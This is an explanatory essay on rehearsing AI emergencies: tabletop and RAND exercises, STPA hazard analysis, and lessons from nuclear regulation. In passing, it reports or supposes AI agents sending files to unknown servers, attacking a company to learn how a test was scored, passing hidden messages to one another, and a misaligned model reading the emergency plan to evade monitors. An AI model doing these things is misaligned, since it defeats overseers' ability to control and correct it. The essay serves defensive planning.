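Competition law may make it harder for rival frontier developers to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

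A company doesn't need an agreement to delay its own model for its own reasons, and the suit didn't stop Anthropic from announcing its pretraining delay ten weeks later. The suit could still make executives more guarded about explaining why they have stopped or saying others should do the same.

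## Crisis exercises and the example of nuclear power

A company that delays a model can use some of the time to rehearse its contingency plan. The cheapest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which the people with duties under the plan meet in a room, and a facilitator presents a scenario and asks them what they would do (US government definition, quoted in Ayala 2016).

### What a tabletop exercise can reveal

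Suppose a facilitator tells managers at an AI company that it is 2 a.m. on a Sunday and an agent is sending files to an unknown server. The infrastructure manager says the head of safety has to order a stop. The head of safety thought the head of research had to agree, but in the scenario the head of research is on a plane. Someone suggests asking the server's owner to block the files, but nobody knows whom to call. Within 20 minutes the group has found a dispute over authority, a missing deputy and a gap in its contact list, and it can fix all three that week.

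An early government exercise was useful mainly for establishing contacts between government and companies. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 people from governments and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. They spent four hours simulating a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). An agency official said the exercise helped the agency learn whom to call at the companies in an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to call in government.

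A tabletop exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers chose the crisis. It probably also makes a group look faster than it would be in a real crisis, since everyone is awake and in the same room. Nor can it show whether the equipment works, because if a manager says "we stop the job", the facilitator will usually accept that it has stopped. A discussion would not have exposed the fault that made OpenAI's automatic stop fail in September 2026.

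For that reason NIST (2006) advises organisations to test their systems as well as exercise their plans. The *Continuum of Exercises* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, likewise separates discussion-based exercises, such as tabletops, from operations-based ones, such as drills and full-scale exercises, in which people carry out the plan. Operations-based exercises take more time and planning, so it makes sense to use a tabletop to settle who gives the order before testing the switch in a drill.

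### Rehearsing the political aftermath

Some of the exercises that AI companies hold are about politics. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expected a cyberattack, most likely one that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027.

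The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and would try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster. Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, and that "these scenarios are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement is reasonable, since a company can rehearse for a fire without expecting one. But it gives no details of what the teams practised or what they changed as a result. OpenAI had also given safety drills lower priority in its framework in 2025.

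The forecast is weak evidence about timing, because the insiders are anonymous and "major event" has no fixed meaning. The report is better evidence of what the companies are preparing for. Briefing legislators could lead to better laws, but it also protects the companies' interests and won't help an engineer stop an agent or a hospital keep its power on.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has published results from several sets of government-style exercises. In its "Day After" format, players take the roles of senior ministers or officials and face a crisis in two turns, with the second usually worse than the first. A standard session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. By October 2025, its researchers had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, a member of the team. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*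 now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute.

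| Exercise | Players | Scenario | What the players lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents (Smith and colleagues) | 50 in four runs, including 17 current or former US officials | A cyberattack through vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators blame AI agents that have spread worldwide | A fast way to identify the attacker, a way to shut down selected machines, and a plan |
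| AI-generated virus (Shenk and colleagues) | 119 in ten runs | The virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Criminal misuse (Shamir and colleagues) | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three runs | Criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears, with few safeguards | Agreed thresholds for a crisis, and independent knowledge of the model |

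In the rogue-agent exercise, the right response depended largely on who was responsible for the attack. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the US might have to move forces to deter further action around Taiwan. If rogue agents were responsible, the US would need China's help at once to lock down networks, and it could hardly seek that help while moving forces to deter China. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

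This difficulty proved real a year later in the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI took four days after the public announcement to recognise its own agents. Nobody had died, and no government was considering a military response.

Players in all four runs also doubted that the US could shut down vulnerable machines on a wide scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on escalating measures against infrastructure. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to organise a response.

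The European officials lost time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. Their governments had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. The open-weight model in the second turn then took away their influence over the first developer.

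These findings show what informed people felt they lacked, but not whether having it would have saved lives. The mix of players also differed between runs of the rogue-agent exercise. Eleven of the 17 officials took part in a single run, while another run's 12 players included one official and nine junior analysts. The scenario also assumed that the agents had already spread around the world, so the players' view that an effective response might be nearly impossible is weak evidence about a real outbreak caught earlier.

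The need for independent technical knowledge is more convincing because it came up in both the American and European cyber exercises, which had different players and causes of attack. Smith and colleagues also suggest a better test, in which future players get one of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, to see whether it helps. If those players still can't agree on a response, the money for developing that capability might do more good elsewhere.

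### Finding scenarios systematically

An exercise prepares people only for the kinds of failure that its writers thought of. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. STPA, short for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method that engineers already use in aviation, railways and defence. It has four stages:

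1. List the losses to prevent, such as the theft of secret code, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the feedback that each controller receives.
3. For every control action, ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for the wrong length of time.
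4. Work out what could cause each of those errors.

Mylius applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might send secret code to outsiders. One control action is an order by the company's safety team to shut the agent down. The analysis finds four ways for that order to go wrong, and each can become a scenario for an exercise:

| What goes wrong with the shutdown | What a facilitator could tell the group | What the group has to settle |
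|---|---|---|
| Nobody orders it during a theft | The alert looks like a familiar fault in a test | Whether staff pause when they are unsure |
| The team orders it when there was no theft | The "secret" files turn out to be public | How to check an alarm, and how to keep one false alarm from discouraging the next stop |
| The order comes too late | The person in charge doesn't answer the phone | When the deputy takes over |
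| It goes on too long | Engineers have fixed the leak, but nobody will approve a restart | Who can end the shutdown, and on what evidence |

The top row resembles OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June 2026. A team that had practised that case might have stopped the test. The last two rows are easy to overlook because people writing a crisis scenario tend to think about the attack rather than an unanswered phone or the week after.

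Some evidence suggests that the method is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects in it. Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It made that judgement in hindsight, and the service was ordinary software.

STPA's findings also depend on the diagram. An analyst who drew OpenAI's software-installation service only as a source of software could have worked through every control action and still missed that agents could use it to leave one another messages. The method doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so someone still has to choose which scenarios to spend an afternoon on.

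### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear plants must rehearse their response to an emergency, and a new plant must do so before it can run at full power, whereas AI companies decide for themselves whether to rehearse. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws partly on nuclear practice in proposing that the US government hold regular AI emergency drills and station auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

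The nuclear rules followed an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water and partly melted on 28 March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but for several days officials gave conflicting advice about whether people nearby should leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published new rules on emergency planning in August 1980.

Section 50.47 of the NRC's regulations bars the agency from issuing a reactor's first operating licence unless it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Plans must generally cover two zones. The main concern within about 10 miles of the plant is direct exposure to a radioactive plume, and within about 50 miles it is contaminated food and water. FEMA assesses the plans of state and local authorities, and the NRC assesses the operator's.

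Appendix E to the same regulations requires a full-participation exercise of the written plans within two years before a site's first full-power licence. The operator and the state and local authorities have to test as much of their plans as they reasonably can without making the public take part. After that, each site holds an exercise every two years. If the NRC finds preparedness at a working plant inadequate and the problems are not corrected within four months, the agency decides whether the reactor should shut down.

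The regulations also settle in advance what counts as a crisis, which the European officials spent so much time arguing about. Each plant has emergency levels tied to instrument readings and other observable signs. Under current rules, operators must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of signs that the plant has passed one of these levels, and to notify state and local authorities within another 15.

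### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant shows what can happen when a company builds before it has settled the emergency plan. The Long Island Lighting Company built the plant on the north shore of Long Island, in Suffolk County, New York. In 1983 the county concluded that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. Residents east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave the island by road. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

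The company wrote its own plan, under which its employees would do much of the work that police and local officials normally do. It rehearsed this plan in February 1986 without the state or county, and an NRC licensing board later found fundamental flaws in it. Meanwhile the plant had a licence for tests at up to 5% of full power, which didn't require approval of the off-site plans.

In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to make it easier to approve a company's plan when local governments refused to cooperate. The agency assumed that officials would still do their best in a real emergency. In early 1989 the company agreed to transfer the plant to a state authority for one dollar, as part of a settlement that also covered its electricity rates. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, but the plant, which had cost roughly $6 billion, never operated commercially.

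The licensing rule didn't stop Shoreham by itself, since the NRC eventually approved the plant. But the rule let the county and state delay the plant for years, until the owner settled. If an emergency plan depends on other people, a company should find out whether they will cooperate before it spends the money. But a rule that requires their cooperation also lets opponents block a project even if a workable plan exists. A similar rule for AI would have to specify whose participation was essential, because a widely used model could affect every town in the country.

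### How far the comparison holds

A nuclear plant has one site, so planners can draw a 10-mile zone around it, count the people inside and estimate how long an evacuation would take. A hosted AI model may run in several data centres and have customers everywhere, and a stolen or open-weight copy could be anywhere. An AI developer could instead list the organisations that would suffer most if the model misbehaved or suddenly stopped, and ask them to take part in the exercise. That list would be much less reliable than a map, and the developer of an open-weight model might not be able to make such a list at all.

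Engineers also know in some detail how a reactor fails. Three Mile Island surprised its operators, but they already knew that a core without enough cooling would overheat. Nobody expected AI agents to attack a company mainly to learn how a test was scored. People running an AI exercise are therefore more likely to rehearse the wrong accident than people running a nuclear one. This is a reason to change the scenario often and to practise actions that help in almost any accident, such as stopping a job and reaching the right people.

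Unlike a reactor, an AI model with access to a company's messages and documents might read the emergency plan, and a misaligned model could use it to avoid the monitors or interfere with the response. The developer should keep the plan, the contact list and a communication channel on systems that the model can't reach. For the same reason, the developer should sometimes hold a drill without announcing it on the company's chat service.

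Nuclear rules for early testing would be a poor guide for AI. Emergency planning can be lighter for a reactor at 5% power because much less can go wrong. But early tests of an AI model can be among its most dangerous moments, so the first crisis exercise would have to come before any test of dangerous abilities.

A two-year interval would also be too long, because OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November. Developers might find it impractical to repeat a full exercise for every model, but they could repeat one whenever they change the monitoring, the stop mechanism or what their models can access.

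The largest difference is that the NRC can refuse a licence and FEMA judges the off-site response, while no American agency has comparable power over AI models in general. A developer that runs its own exercise can also decide that it passed. But the most useful part of the nuclear approach, a live rehearsal with outside assessors, doesn't depend on a licensing system. A developer could have a harmless program imitate an escape at night, without warning the staff on call, while an outside assessor timed how long the staff took to notice it, decide what to do and stop it.
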